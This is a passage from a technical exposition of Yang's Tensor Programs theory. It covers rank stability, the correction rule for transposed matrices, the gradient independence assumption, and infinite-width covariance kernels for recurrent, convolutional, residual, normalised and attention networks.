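The theorem itself would also fail for some functions, such as the function $\psi$ that equals 1 when a neuron's entries in the first two products are equal and 0 otherwise. The limiting rules make the two entries identical, so the predicted average is 1, but at finite width the entries differ at every neuron and the average is 0.

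A NETSOR program cannot contain this example, because the program's coefficients may not depend on $n$. A program in the extended language can contain it, because functions there may use averages over a layer. The average of $n$ independent standard Gaussian entries has typical size $1/\sqrt n$ and tends to zero, so it can replace the factor $1/\sqrt n$. The extended language therefore needs a separate assumption about ranks.

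Ordinary programs need no such assumption, because a linear relation that holds in the limit also holds exactly at large widths. Yang calls this property rank stability, and it makes the pseudoinverses converge. The proof, which Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) sets out for programs with transposes, runs as a second induction alongside the first. It maintains a "core set" of G-vars with three properties:

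- At every sufficiently large width, each G-var so far is a linear combination of the core vectors, with coefficients that do not depend on the width.
- In the limit, the entries of the core vectors have a joint probability density that is positive almost everywhere, so a set has probability zero exactly when it has zero volume.
- For any set of zero volume chosen in advance, no neuron has its core entries in that set once the width is large enough.

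Suppose $Z^{\bar y} = \sum_i b_i Z^{y^i}$, where $Z^u$ is the limiting random variable of the entries of a vector $u$. Every vector in the program is a fixed function of the core vectors, applied neuron by neuron, so the difference $\bar y - \sum_i b_i y^i$ is also such a function. Call it $f$. In the limit, $f$ is zero with probability 1, so by the second property the set where $f$ is not zero has zero volume. By the third property, no neuron of a wide network has its core-vector entries in that set, so $\bar y = \sum_i b_i y^i$ holds exactly.

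The third property is necessary because two functions can agree with probability 1 on a Gaussian variable and still disagree in a finite network. For example, the constant function 1 and the function that equals 1 everywhere except at 0, where it equals 0, would disagree if some neuron's pre-activation were exactly 0. The third property excludes this.

When the program computes a new product $\bar g = W\bar y$, the core set may have to grow. If the limiting fresh variance is zero, then $\bar y$ is a linear combination of earlier vectors in the limit. By rank stability, the same is true at large finite widths, so the fresh variance is zero there too. Multiplying by $W$ makes $\bar g$ the same combination of earlier products, and the core set doesn't change. If the limiting fresh variance is positive, $\bar g$ joins the core set. Its fresh Gaussian part spreads its entries over the whole real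 line whatever the values of the other core vectors, which preserves both the density and the avoidance of zero-volume sets.

### Multiplying by the transpose

So far, reusing a matrix has not changed the covariance rules, but using its transpose does. Let $A$ be a square matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, and let $x$ be a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussian entries, independent of $A$. (Unlike a network input, $x$ has the same length as the layer width.) The entries of $Ax$ have variance close to 1. If $A^\top$ were independent of $A$, the entries of $A^\top A x$ would also be Gaussian with variance 1, and they would be independent of those of $x$.

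Writing out one entry shows that this is wrong:

$$(A^\top A x)_\alpha = x_\alpha\sum_\beta A_{\beta\alpha}^2 + \sum_\beta\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha} A_{\beta\alpha}A_{\beta\gamma}\,x_\gamma.$$

The first sum has $n$ terms with mean $1/n$, so it is close to 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.045 at width 1000. The double sum has about $n^2$ uncorrelated terms with mean zero and variance $1/n^2$, and its limit is Gaussian with variance 1. In the limit, $A^\top A x$ therefore behaves like $x$ plus independent standard Gaussian noise, and its entries have variance 2.

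Gaussian conditioning gives the same answer with less work. With $y = Ax$, substituting the formula for $A$ given $y$ yields

$$A^\top y \stackrel{d}{=} \frac{\|y\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,x + \left(I - \frac{x\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)\tilde A^\top y.$$

The ratio $\|y\|^2/\|x\|^2$ tends to 1. The vector $\tilde A^\top y$ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance close to 1, and removing its component along $x$ affects only one direction out of $n$.

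The second moment of $A^\top A$ provides a check on the variance. The average squared entry of $A^\top A x$ is $\frac1n x^\top (A^\top A)^2 x$. Since $x$ has independent standard entries, the expectation over $x$ is the trace of $(A^\top A)^2$ divided by $n$. Averaging this over a Gaussian matrix $A$ gives exactly $2 + 1/n$, which is 2.001 at a width of 1000. A quicker way to see that the fresh-matrix prediction fails is to average $x_\alpha (A^\top A x)_\alpha$ over all entries. This average is $\|Ax\|^2/n$, which is positive and close to 1, whereas the prediction is zero.

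The result need not be Gaussian either. If $x$ is the ReLU of a standard Gaussian vector, then $A^\top A x$ behaves like $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. Its entries have a skewed distribution with mean 0.399, although the NETSOR rules assign mean zero to every matrix product.

### The correction rule

*Tensor Programs III* gives a rule that covers every such case. The limit of a product is the sum of two random variables,

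$$Z^{Wy} = \hat Z^{Wy} + \dot Z^{Wy}.$$

The first, $\hat Z^{Wy}$, is the Gaussian part. It follows the NETSOR rules as if $W$ and $W^\top$ were unrelated matrices. It has mean zero, its covariance with $\hat Z^{W\bar y}$ is $\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^y Z^{\bar y}]$, and it is independent of the Gaussian parts of products with any other matrix, including $W^\top$. The second variable is the correction,

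$$\dot Z^{Wy} = \sigma_W^2\sum_u Z^u\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z^y}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top u}}\right],$$

where the sum runs over all vectors $u$ that the program multiplied by $W^\top$ on the way to $y$. To take the derivative, write $Z^y$ as a function of the Gaussian parts of all earlier products and differentiate with respect to one of them. If the program never uses $W^\top$, the sum is empty and the NETSOR rule returns.

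Stein's lemma explains the form of the correction. If $w$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$, then $\mathbb{E}[w f(w)] = v\,\mathbb{E}[f'(w)]$. Entry $\alpha$ of $Wy$ is $\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}\,y_\beta$. If $y$ depends on $W^\top u$, then increasing $W_{\alpha\beta}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ increases entry $\beta$ of $W^\top u$ by $\epsilon u_\alpha$, which changes $y_\beta$ by $\epsilon u_\alpha$ times its derivative with respect to that entry. By the lemma, the expected value of $W_{\alpha\beta}\,y_\beta$ is $\sigma_W^2/n$ times $u_\alpha$ times the expected derivative. The correction is the sum of these $n$ terms, which are each tiny but all proportional to the same $u_\alpha$.

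In the example $A^\top A x$, the matrix being applied is $A^\top$, and the earlier product with its transpose is $Ax$. The derivative of $Ax$ with respect to itself is 1, so the correction is $Z^x$, as before. With an activation function in between, $A^\top\phi(Ax)$ has the correction $Z^x\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)]$ and a Gaussian part of variance $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, the correction is $Z^x/2$ and the Gaussian part has variance 1/2, so the total variance is 3/4. For $\phi(u) = u^2$, the expected derivative is zero, so there is no correction even though the program uses the transpose.

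The derivative need not exist everywhere. A step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, has zero derivative except at the jump, so Yang uses Stein's lemma to compute the coefficient as $\mathbb{E}[z\,\phi(z)] = 0.399$ instead of averaging the derivative. In general, the coefficients come from a regression like the one in Gaussian conditioning.

Repeated use of $A$ and $A^\top$ makes the corrections pile up. Let $a = Ax$, $b = A^\top a$, $c = Ab$ and $d = A^\top c$. The rules give

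$$Z^a = \hat Z^a, \qquad Z^b = \hat Z^b + Z^x, \qquad Z^c = \hat Z^c + Z^a, \qquad Z^d = \hat Z^d + Z^x + Z^b.$$

The Gaussian parts $\hat Z^a$ and $\hat Z^c$ are correlated because they come from the same matrix. The variance of $\hat Z^c$ is $\mathbb{E}[(Z^b)^2] = 2$, and its covariance with $\hat Z^a$ is $\mathbb{E}[Z^b Z^x] = 1$, so the variance of $Z^c$ is $2 + 1 + 2\times 1 = 5$. A similar sum gives a variance of 14 for $Z^d$.

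| Vector | Limiting variance | Prediction with a fresh $A^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Ax$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A^\top A x$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A A^\top A x$ | 5 | 1 |
| $A^\top A A^\top A x$ | 14 | 1 |

For $k = 1$ to 4, the limits of the trace of $(A^\top A)^k$ divided by $n$ are 1, 2, 5 and 14, which are Catalan numbers, a sequence familiar from counting problems. Yang uses this connection to reprove two classical theorems about random matrices, including the semicircle law, which describes the eigenvalues of $W + W^\top$. The usual proof expands the trace into products of matrix entries and counts those that contribute to the limit. Yang instead writes the powers of the matrix as a tensor program and applies the correction rule line by line. The program can also contain activation functions, which the expansion in matrix entries cannot handle cleanly.

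The master theorem with corrections needs only two changes to the proof. First, the conditioning formula must take account of products with the transpose. Let $G = WY$ and $P = W^\top U$ collect the earlier products in the two directions. Given all of them,

$$W \stackrel{d}{=} G Y^{+} + (U^{+})^\top P^\top - (U^{+})^\top P^\top Y Y^{+} + \Pi_U^\perp\,\tilde W\,\Pi_Y^\perp,$$

where $\Pi_Y^\perp$ and $\Pi_U^\perp$ remove from a vector its components along the columns of $Y$ and $U$. The first two terms reproduce the earlier products, and the third subtracts what they count twice. Multiplying by a new vector $\bar y$ gives a combination of earlier products $g^i$, as before, plus a combination of the vectors $u^j$ that the program had multiplied by $W^\top$. Yang shows that the corrections already inside the $g^i$ and the new multiples of the $u^j$ add up to $\dot Z^{W\bar y}$.

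Second, the entries of the fresh Gaussian part are no longer independent, because $\Pi_U^\perp$ mixes them. The dependence is weak: if $\Pi_U^\perp$ removes $k$ directions, the squared correlations, summed over all pairs of neurons, are at most $k(k+1)/2$ at any width. For $k = 2$ and 1000 neurons, the sum is at most 3 over 499,500 pairs. Yang proves a law of large numbers for such weakly correlated Gaussians, which replaces the ordinary one in step 3 of the induction. The theorem requires functions that grow no faster than some power of their arguments, so it does not cover the exponential activation function, which the transpose-free version allows.

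A network that uses both a matrix and its transpose in its forward pass can still converge to a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit. Its hidden pre-activations may be far from Gaussian, but the earlier argument for the output kernel requires only a master theorem for the last hidden layer and Gaussian output weights that are not used elsewhere in the program. Reusing the matrix changes only the value of the kernel. In a linear network whose second matrix is $A$ and whose third is $A^\top$, an input that gives pre-activations of variance 1 in the first layer gives variance 2 in the third, so the output variance is double what it would be with independent matrices.

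The same correction appeared earlier, under another name, in approximate message passing, a family of algorithms that, for example, recover a signal from noisy linear measurements by repeatedly multiplying by a random matrix and applying a function to each coordinate. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021) explains the version with a symmetric matrix $W$, where every reuse of the matrix is also a use of its transpose. The iteration is $h^{k+1} = W m^k - b_k m^{k-1}$, where the vector $m^k$ is a function of earlier iterates. The product $W m^k$ is not Gaussian in the limit, and the subtracted term, called the Onsager correction, cancels the non-Gaussian part. A neural network does not subtract this term, so the non-Gaussian part remains and a tensor program has to track it.

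Yang's theorem covers only Gaussian matrices, but Yang expected it to hold for matrices with other independent entries too. *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (2026) extends the Gaussian limit for message passing to non-Gaussian matrices.

### Gradients and the gradient independence assumption

Nearly every network uses transposes during training. For a fully connected network with output $v\cdot\phi(h^L)/\sqrt n$, let $e^l$ be $\sqrt n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to the pre-activations $h^l$. The chain rule gives

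$$e^L = \phi'(h^L)\odot v, \qquad e^{l-1} = \phi'(h^{l-1})\odot\big((W^l)^\top e^l\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The backward pass multiplies by $(W^l)^\top$ a vector that depends on $h^l$, which the forward pass computed with $W^l$. The gradient independence assumption treats the transposed matrices in the backward pass as independent of the matrices in the forward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues relied on it when they derived that each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by $\chi_1$, and their results agreed with simulations.

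*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a simple condition under which the assumption leads to the right limits. The output weights must have mean zero, be drawn independently of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. The assumption concerns the hidden matrices, but the condition restricts only the output weights, so it still holds if the network shares a hidden matrix between layers, as a recurrent network does.

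The correction rule shows why the condition works. The forward pass uses $W^L$ to compute $h^L$, so the correction to $(W^L)^\top e^L$ is proportional to the expected derivative of $e^L$ with respect to $h^L$, which is $\mathbb{E}[\phi''(Z^{h^L})\,Z^v]$. This expectation is zero because $v$ is independent of $h^L$ and has mean zero. In the limit, $(W^L)^\top e^L$ is therefore purely Gaussian, with mean zero, and independent of the forward pass. It replaces $v$ in the same argument for the layer below, and the argument repeats down to the first layer.

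The assumption removes only the dependence between the forward and backward passes. When a recurrent network multiplies several gradient vectors by the same $W^\top$, the results remain correlated, and the covariance rule for repeated products still applies to them. Yang used the condition to compute limiting neural tangent kernels, which depend on averages of products of gradients, for a recurrent network, a transformer and a ReLU network with batch normalisation. The kernels agreed with simulations of finite networks at widths from 64 to 8192.

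The condition fails if the output is a plain average of the last layer. Yang's counterexample has two hidden layers and the activation function $\phi(u) = u^2$ in the second. The first layer's activations are all equal to 1, so $h^2 = W^2\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $W^2$ has entries of variance $1/n$. The output is the average of the squared entries of $h^2$. Multiplied by $n$, its gradient with respect to the first layer's activations is

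$$2\,(W^2)^\top W^2\,\mathbf 1.$$

Under the gradient independence assumption, the gradient's entries would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The correction rule gives $2(1 + \zeta)$ with $\zeta$ a standard Gaussian, so the mean is 2 and the variance 4. The average squared gradient is 8, twice its value under the independence assumption. We can check the mean by multiplying all the first-layer activations by $1+\epsilon$. This multiplies the output, which is close to 1, by $(1+\epsilon)^2$, so the output rises by about $2\epsilon$ and the average gradient entry must be about 2.

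In the same network, the size of the error depends on the second layer's activation function. For ReLU, the gradient vector at $h^2$ is a step function, so the gradient in the first layer has mean 0.399 and variance 1/2. The assumption gives the right variance but the wrong mean, so it underestimates the average square by about 24%. For tanh, the second derivative is an odd function with expected value zero, so the assumption gives the right limit even though the condition fails. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Some language models also violate the condition by using the same matrix to embed the input words and to produce the output, and for them one has to check whether the corrections vanish.

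*Tensor Programs III* justifies a stronger form of the assumption, for whole matrices instead of individual gradient vectors. The Jacobian of a layer, which describes how small changes in its input change its output, has the form $DW$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries $\phi'(h_\alpha)$. The spread of the singular values of a deep network's full Jacobian determines how much a backward pass distorts gradients. Earlier calculations of this spread assumed that $D$ and $W$ are asymptotically free, a large-matrix counterpart of independence between random numbers, even though $D$ depends on $W$ through $h = Wx$. Yang proves that a random network's weight matrices are asymptotically free from all diagonal matrices formed from bounded functions of its pre-activations, for any architecture that a tensor program with transposes can express.

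Freeness describes typical directions, but a particular direction can behave differently. Let $\phi$ be the error function, let $W$ have entries of variance $1/n$, and let $x$ have average square 1. For a random vector $u$ independent of the network, the squared length of $DWu$ is about $4/(\pi\sqrt5) = 0.569$ times that of $u$, the value of $\chi_1$ at $\sigma_w^2 = q^* = 1$. For $u = x$ the factor is 0.114, about a fifth as large, because the neurons with large pre-activations contribute most to the squared length of $Wx$ and have the smallest derivatives. The direction $x$ is only one of $n$, so it does not affect the limiting distribution of the singular values.

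## Covariances in recurrent, convolutional, normalised and attention networks

In a fully connected network, the covariance rules reduce to one recursion over layers and pairs of inputs. In other architectures, the same rules give a recursion over different pairs, or one whose expectation involves more than two Gaussian variables. Yang works out the kernels of most common architectures, and in simulations of four of them, the measured kernels approach the predicted ones as the width grows.

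### Recurrent networks

A simple recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, where a token is, for example, a word encoded as a list of $d$ numbers. After the $t$-th token $x^t(a)$ of sequence $a$, its pre-activations are

$$h^t(a) = W\phi(h^{t-1}(a)) + U x^t(a) + b.$$

The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ act at every step, and the entries of $U$ have variance $\sigma_U^2/d$. Because $W$ is the same throughout, its products at different steps are correlated, and the recursion needs a covariance for every pair of (sequence, time) combinations:

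$$\Sigma(h^t(a),h^s(b)) = \sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] + \sigma_U^2\,\frac{x^t(a)\cdot x^s(b)}{d} + \sigma_b^2.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the limiting Gaussians for $h^{t-1}(a)$ and $h^{s-1}(b)$. The first term is zero if $t = 1$ or $s = 1$, because no state precedes the first token. Two states are thus similar if their latest tokens are similar and their previous states are similar.

Suppose a recurrent network has ReLU activations, $\sigma_W^2 = 1$, $\sigma_U^2 = 2$ and no biases. With tokens $p = (1,0)$ and $q = (0,1)$, sequence $a$ is $p, q$ and sequence $b$ is $q, q$. At the first step only the input term contributes, so each state has variance 1 and the states of the two sequences are uncorrelated. At the second step, ReLU halves the average square of the previous state and the new token adds 1, so the variance is 1.5. The covariance between the sequences is then $1/(2\pi)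 \approx 0.159$ from the uncorrelated first states, plus 1 from the shared token $q$.

| | $a$, step 1 | $a$, step 2 | $b$, step 1 | $b$, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, step 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.159 |
| $b$, step 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, step 2 | 0 | 1.159 | 1 | 1.5 |

After two tokens the correlation between the sequences is $1.159/1.5 = 0.773$. The second token is $q$ in both, and the correlation is below 1 only because their first tokens differ.

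The entries that pair different steps matter when sequences have different lengths. If $a$ continues with another $q$, its third state has covariance $0.515 + 1 = 1.515$ with the second state of $b$. The 0.515 comes from the entry for step 2 of $a$ and step 1 of $b$. Yang's example uses two sentences about a fox jumping over a dog, one of 7 words and one of 9. The longer one only adds "quick" and "lazy". The network produces an output after each word, so the kernel is a $16 \times 16$ matrix. The output after "lazy" in one sentence and the output after "dog" in the other are strongly correlated, even though the two words have dissimilar encodings, because the words before them are nearly the same.

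To compute covariances between states at the same step, the only state covariances the recursion needs are those from the previous step. Two sequences of equal length therefore have the same final-output covariance whether the network shares $W$ across steps or draws a fresh $W$ for each one. Sharing matters only when states from different steps are compared or averaged.

Gated networks require expectations over more Gaussian variables. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each new state mixes the old state with a candidate state, in proportions called gates that lie between 0 and 1 and differ from neuron to neuron. Unrolled over time, the state is a sum over all past steps, in which each candidate is multiplied by its own gate and by one minus each later gate. The gates and the candidates come from different matrices, so they are independent in the limit, and each term in the covariance is a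 candidate expectation times a gate expectation. The gate expectation involves a Gaussian variable for every step. Yang makes it computable by using $(1 + \mathrm{erf})/2$ as the gate function. The added-noise trick used to derive the covariance formula for the error function then turns the expected product of gates into the probability that all entries of a Gaussian vector are positive, which standard software can evaluate.

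### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional network has a vector of $n$ activations at each position of an image, one per channel, and the number of channels plays the role of the width. The pre-activations at position $\alpha$ are

$$h^l_\alpha(x) = \sum_\beta W^l_\beta\,\phi(h^{l-1}_{\alpha+\beta}(x)) + b^l,$$

where $\beta$ runs over the $k$ offsets that the filter covers. The matrices $W^l_\beta$ are independent of each other, with entries of variance $\sigma_w^2/(kn)$, and every position uses the same ones. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, give the recursion, which for equal weight variances at all offsets is

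$$\Sigma^l_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\sum_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_{\alpha+\beta})\,\phi(z'_{\alpha'+\beta})\big].$$

The Gaussians $z$ and $z'$ have the covariance of layer $l-1$ for the inputs $x$ and $x'$. Both positions shift by the same offset $\beta$ because only products with the same $W^l_\beta$ are correlated. Yang's summary of the algorithm sums over all pairs of offsets, including unequal ones, which conflicts with the covariance rule and with Yang's formula for the individual products.

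How the network reads out its last layer determines which of these covariances matter. With $m$ positions, it can give each position its own output weights or first average the activations over all positions, which is called global average pooling. The output kernels are, respectively,

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{m}\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_\alpha)\phi(z'_\alpha)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_v^2}{m^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_\alpha)\phi(z'_{\alpha'})].$$

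Suppose $x$ is a long row of dark pixels with a single bright one, and $x'$ is the same row with the bright pixel shifted by one place. The network has one hidden layer with ReLU, no biases and a filter three pixels wide. The bright pixel affects three positions in each image, and the two images share two of these. At each shared position, different matrices multiply the bright pixel in the two images, so the pre-activations are independent. Without pooling, the outputs have correlation $(2/(2\pi))/(3/2) = 0.21$. If the bright pixel moves by three places or more, the correlation is 0. With pooling, the outputs are identical if the bright pixel stays away from the edges, because the average contains the same activations in a different order.

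Without pooling, the kernel depends only on covariances between activations at the same position in the two inputs, and the recursion computes these from same-position covariances in the layer below. Sharing weights across positions doesn't affect these covariances, so Novak and colleagues conclude that a convolutional network without pooling has the same limit as a locally connected one, which has the same filter shape but separate weights at every position. A convolutional layer is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting its input shifts its activations by the same amount. In the infinite-channel limit, this property has no effect unless pooling turns it into invariance, so that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged.

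Their experiments with eight-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The Gaussian processes for convolutional and locally connected networks performed identically, and pooling improved only the convolutional one. In finite networks trained by gradient descent, however, weight sharing improved accuracy significantly even without pooling.

Pooling also increases the computation needed for the kernel. For each pair of $32\times32$ images, it requires covariances between all of the roughly one million pairs of positions, rather than only the 1024 pairs of equal positions. Where the exact calculation was infeasible, Novak and colleagues estimated the kernel by averaging over many random finite networks.

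### Residual connections

With a residual connection, another name for a skip connection, a layer computes, for example, $h^l = h^{l-1} + W^l\phi(h^{l-1})$. The new matrix $W^l$ makes its product uncorrelated with $h^{l-1}$, so the cross terms vanish and the covariances add:

$$\Sigma^l(x,x') = \Sigma^{l-1}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')].$$

A residual layer adds its branch's covariance to the old covariance, so inputs become correlated more slowly than in an ordinary network. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and two orthogonal inputs of variance 1, two residual layers raise the correlation from 0 to 0.159 and then 0.281, while two ordinary layers raise it to 0.318 and then 0.494. But the variance doubles at every residual layer. A weight variance of $2/L$ in each of $L$ layers would instead multiply the variance by $1 + 1/L$ per layer, so it would grow by less than a factor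 of $e$ in total.

The covariances add because the branch ends in a weight matrix. If a network adds the activations of two layers and multiplies the sum by the next matrix, the cross terms are products of mean activations, which are zero for tanh but not for ReLU. With unit-variance pre-activations, the two ReLU activations each contribute an average square of 1/2, and the cross terms add $2 \times 0.159 = 0.318$.

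### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation takes one neuron's pre-activations on a batch of $B$ inputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The batch size stays fixed as the width grows, so the basic language NETSOR can express the operation as a function of $B$ numbers applied neuron by neuron. Let $\tilde\phi$ be this normalisation followed by the activation function. The $B \times B$ covariance matrix of the next layer is

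$$\Sigma^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\phi(\zeta)\,\tilde\phi(\zeta)^\top\big], \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma^l).$$

With batch normalisation, each input's activations depend on the rest of its batch, so one cannot compute the covariance of two inputs from only their two variances and their covariance in the previous layer.

When a batch contains two different inputs, batch normalisation gives each neuron the values $+1$ and $-1$, in some order. After ReLU, each neuron is active on exactly one of the inputs, so the average square is 1/2 and the average product is 0, however similar the inputs were originally.

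For batch-normalised ReLU, the covariance for larger batches reduces from a $B$-dimensional integral to a one-dimensional one. Let $y$ be $\zeta$ minus the mean of its entries. Since $\phi(cu) = c\,\phi(u)$ for $c > 0$, the division by the standard deviation becomes a factor $B/\|y\|^2 = B\int_0^\infty e^{-s\|y\|^2}ds$ outside the product of activations. For each $s$, multiplying the Gaussian density by $e^{-s\|y\|^2}$ gives another Gaussian density up to a factor that depends only on $s$, so the ReLU formula applies and leaves only the integral over $s$. If the inputs belong to two different batches, the same method leaves a two-dimensional integral.

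### Layer normalisation and the extended language

For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the $n$ activations in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. NETSOR cannot express this because it applies fixed functions to each neuron separately, whereas the mean and standard deviation depend on all the neurons. NETSOR cannot express attention for the same reason.

Yang's extended language, NETSOR$^+$, adds a type for such scalars and two rules. One rule computes a scalar as an average over neurons,

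$$\theta = \frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n \psi(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha;\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r),$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ are earlier scalars. The other lets a function applied neuron by neuron take scalars as parameters. By the master theorem for this language, each scalar converges to a constant, the corresponding Gaussian expectation. The covariance rules stay the same except that each scalar takes its limiting value. The program's order prevents circularity, since the limit of a scalar depends only on variables that precede it.

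For layer normalisation, let $\Omega(x,x')$ be the limiting average product of the activations for two inputs before normalisation, and let $\nu(x)$ be their limiting mean. After normalisation the average product is

$$\frac{\Omega(x,x') - \nu(x)\nu(x')}{\sqrt{\big(\Omega(x,x)-\nu(x)^2\big)\big(\Omega(x',x')-\nu(x')^2\big)}}.$$

Layer normalisation thus replaces covariances by correlations. Applied before the activation function in a network without biases, it removes differences in scale but leaves the ReLU recursion for correlations unchanged, because pre-activations already have mean zero. Applied after ReLU, it also removes the positive mean, which would otherwise push correlations upwards. If two pre-activations have correlation 0.5, the correlation in the next layer is 0.609 with ReLU alone and 0.426 with ReLU followed by layer normalisation. With normalisation after ReLU, uncorrelated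 pre-activations stay uncorrelated, as with the shifted ReLU.

### Attention with scores divided by the width

Attention, the central operation of transformers, mixes information across the tokens of a sequence. Let $y^i$ be the activations at token $i$ of a sequence of $T$ tokens. Three matrices produce a query $q^i = W^Q y^i$, a key $k^i = W^K y^i$ and a value $v^i = W^V y^i$. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

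$$c_{ij} = \frac{q^i\cdot k^j}{n}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{c_{im}}}, \qquad o^i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v^j.$$

The score is an average over neurons, so NETSOR$^+$ covers it. Standard transformers divide by $\sqrt n$ instead, which leaves the scores random in the limit. With division by $n$, the score converges to $\mathring c_{ij} = \Sigma(q^i,k^j)$ and the weights converge to constants $\mathring a_{ij}$. The output is then a linear combination of Gaussian vectors with fixed coefficients, and the rule for linear combinations gives the kernel:

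$$\Sigma(o^i(x),o^{i'}(x')) = \sum_{j,j'}\mathring a_{ij}(x)\,\mathring a_{i'j'}(x')\,\Sigma(v^j(x),v^{j'}(x')).$$

If $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are independent, as in a standard initialisation, the covariance rule gives $\Sigma(q^i,k^j) = 0$. All scores then tend to zero, every attention weight tends to $1/T$, and attention becomes average pooling, as Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) explain in *Infinite attention*. Every position therefore has the same output, whatever its token.

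One suggestion is to use the same initial matrix for queries and keys. The score then tends to the covariance between the two tokens' queries, so each token gives more weight to tokens like itself. If two tokens are uncorrelated and their queries and values have variance 1, the limiting score is 1 for a token with itself and 0 with the other token, so the weights are $e/(e+1) = 0.731$ and 0.269. The outputs have variance $0.731^2 + 0.269^2 = 0.607$ and covariance $2 \times 0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.393$, a correlation of 0.648. With independent matrices, the correlation would be 1. If the queries have variance 4, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the correlation falls to 0.037.

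Yang's transformer kernel goes further and uses the same vectors $k^i$ as queries, keys and values. It also includes a residual connection, layer normalisation and a mask that stops each token from using later ones. If $\Delta$ is the matrix of limiting attention weights, the matrix of average products after these steps is

$$D^{-1/2}(I+\Delta)\,\Sigma^k\,(I+\Delta)^\top D^{-1/2}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, and $D$ is the diagonal of $(I+\Delta)\Sigma^k(I+\Delta)^\top$, which layer normalisation divides out. The residual branch and the attention output combine the same vectors, so their covariances do not add. They would add if the attention layer used separate values from a fresh matrix. For two uncorrelated tokens of variance 1, the first token can attend only to itself, so the rows of $\Delta$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.269, 0.731)$, and the formula gives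 a correlation of 0.154.

Even with shared queries and keys, attention with scores divided by $n$ cannot reproduce the kernel of a convolution in the wide limit. Hron and colleagues prove this for every choice of limiting attention weights. They also cite a result that a finite attention layer with enough heads, which are parallel copies with separate weights, can reproduce any convolution. In the attention kernel, the coefficients of $\Sigma(v^j,v^{j'})$ form a matrix of rank 1, the product of a column of weights and a row of weights. A convolution with $k$ offsets has coefficient $1/k$ on each of its $k$ matching pairs of positions and zero elsewhere, which gives a matrix of rank $k$. Additional heads do not help, because in the limit they all have the same attention weights.

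### Why the extended language needs more conditions

The master theorem for NETSOR allows discontinuous functions, but NETSOR$^+$ needs some smoothness in the scalars. At finite width a function uses $\theta$, while the theorem evaluates it at the limit $\mathring\theta$. Yang therefore requires each function to be "parameter-controlled" at the limit. This means that $\phi(\cdot;\mathring\theta)$ satisfies the earlier growth condition and that

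$$|\phi(x;\theta) - \phi(x;\mathring\theta)| \le f(\theta)\,\bar\phi(x),$$

where $\bar\phi$ also satisfies the growth condition and $f$ is continuous at $\mathring\theta$ with $f(\mathring\theta) = 0$. The function may still be discontinuous in $x$. To see why the condition is necessary, let $\psi(x;\theta)$ be 1 if $\theta x \ne 0$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta = 1/n$. The average of $\psi$ over Gaussian entries is 1 at every width, but the theorem would predict 0, the value at $\theta = 0$.

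Layer normalisation satisfies the condition as long as the limiting variance is positive. This can fail after an attention layer with independent queries and keys. With two tokens, the difference between the layer's outputs is $o^1 - o^2 = \varepsilon\,(v^1 - v^2)$, where $\varepsilon = a_{11} - a_{21}$ is a random number of typical size $1/(2\sqrt n)$ for uncorrelated tokens with queries and keys of variance 1. The limiting variance of this difference is therefore zero. Applying layer normalisation to the difference removes the size of $\varepsilon$ but keeps its sign. For values of variance 1, the average product of the result with $v^1$ is then close to $+0.71$ or $-0.71$, depending on the sign of $\varepsilon$, so it does not converge to a constant as the width grows.

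The other condition, which the proof of the master theorem needs, is that any linear relation that holds in the limit also holds exactly at large widths. NETSOR programs guarantee this, but programs with scalars do not. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* explains that a scalar computed from the network is constant at infinite width but fluctuates at finite width, so a relation that relies on its limiting value need not hold exactly in any finite network.

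For example, in the same attention layer, $o^1 = o^2$ in the limit, but the two vectors differ slightly at finite width. If a later matrix multiplies both, their matrix of inner products, divided by $n$, has rank 2 at every finite width but rank 1 in the limit. At a width of 1000 its inverse has entries of about 2000, whereas the pseudoinverse of the limit has entries of 0.5. Yang's assumption of rank stability excludes this network.

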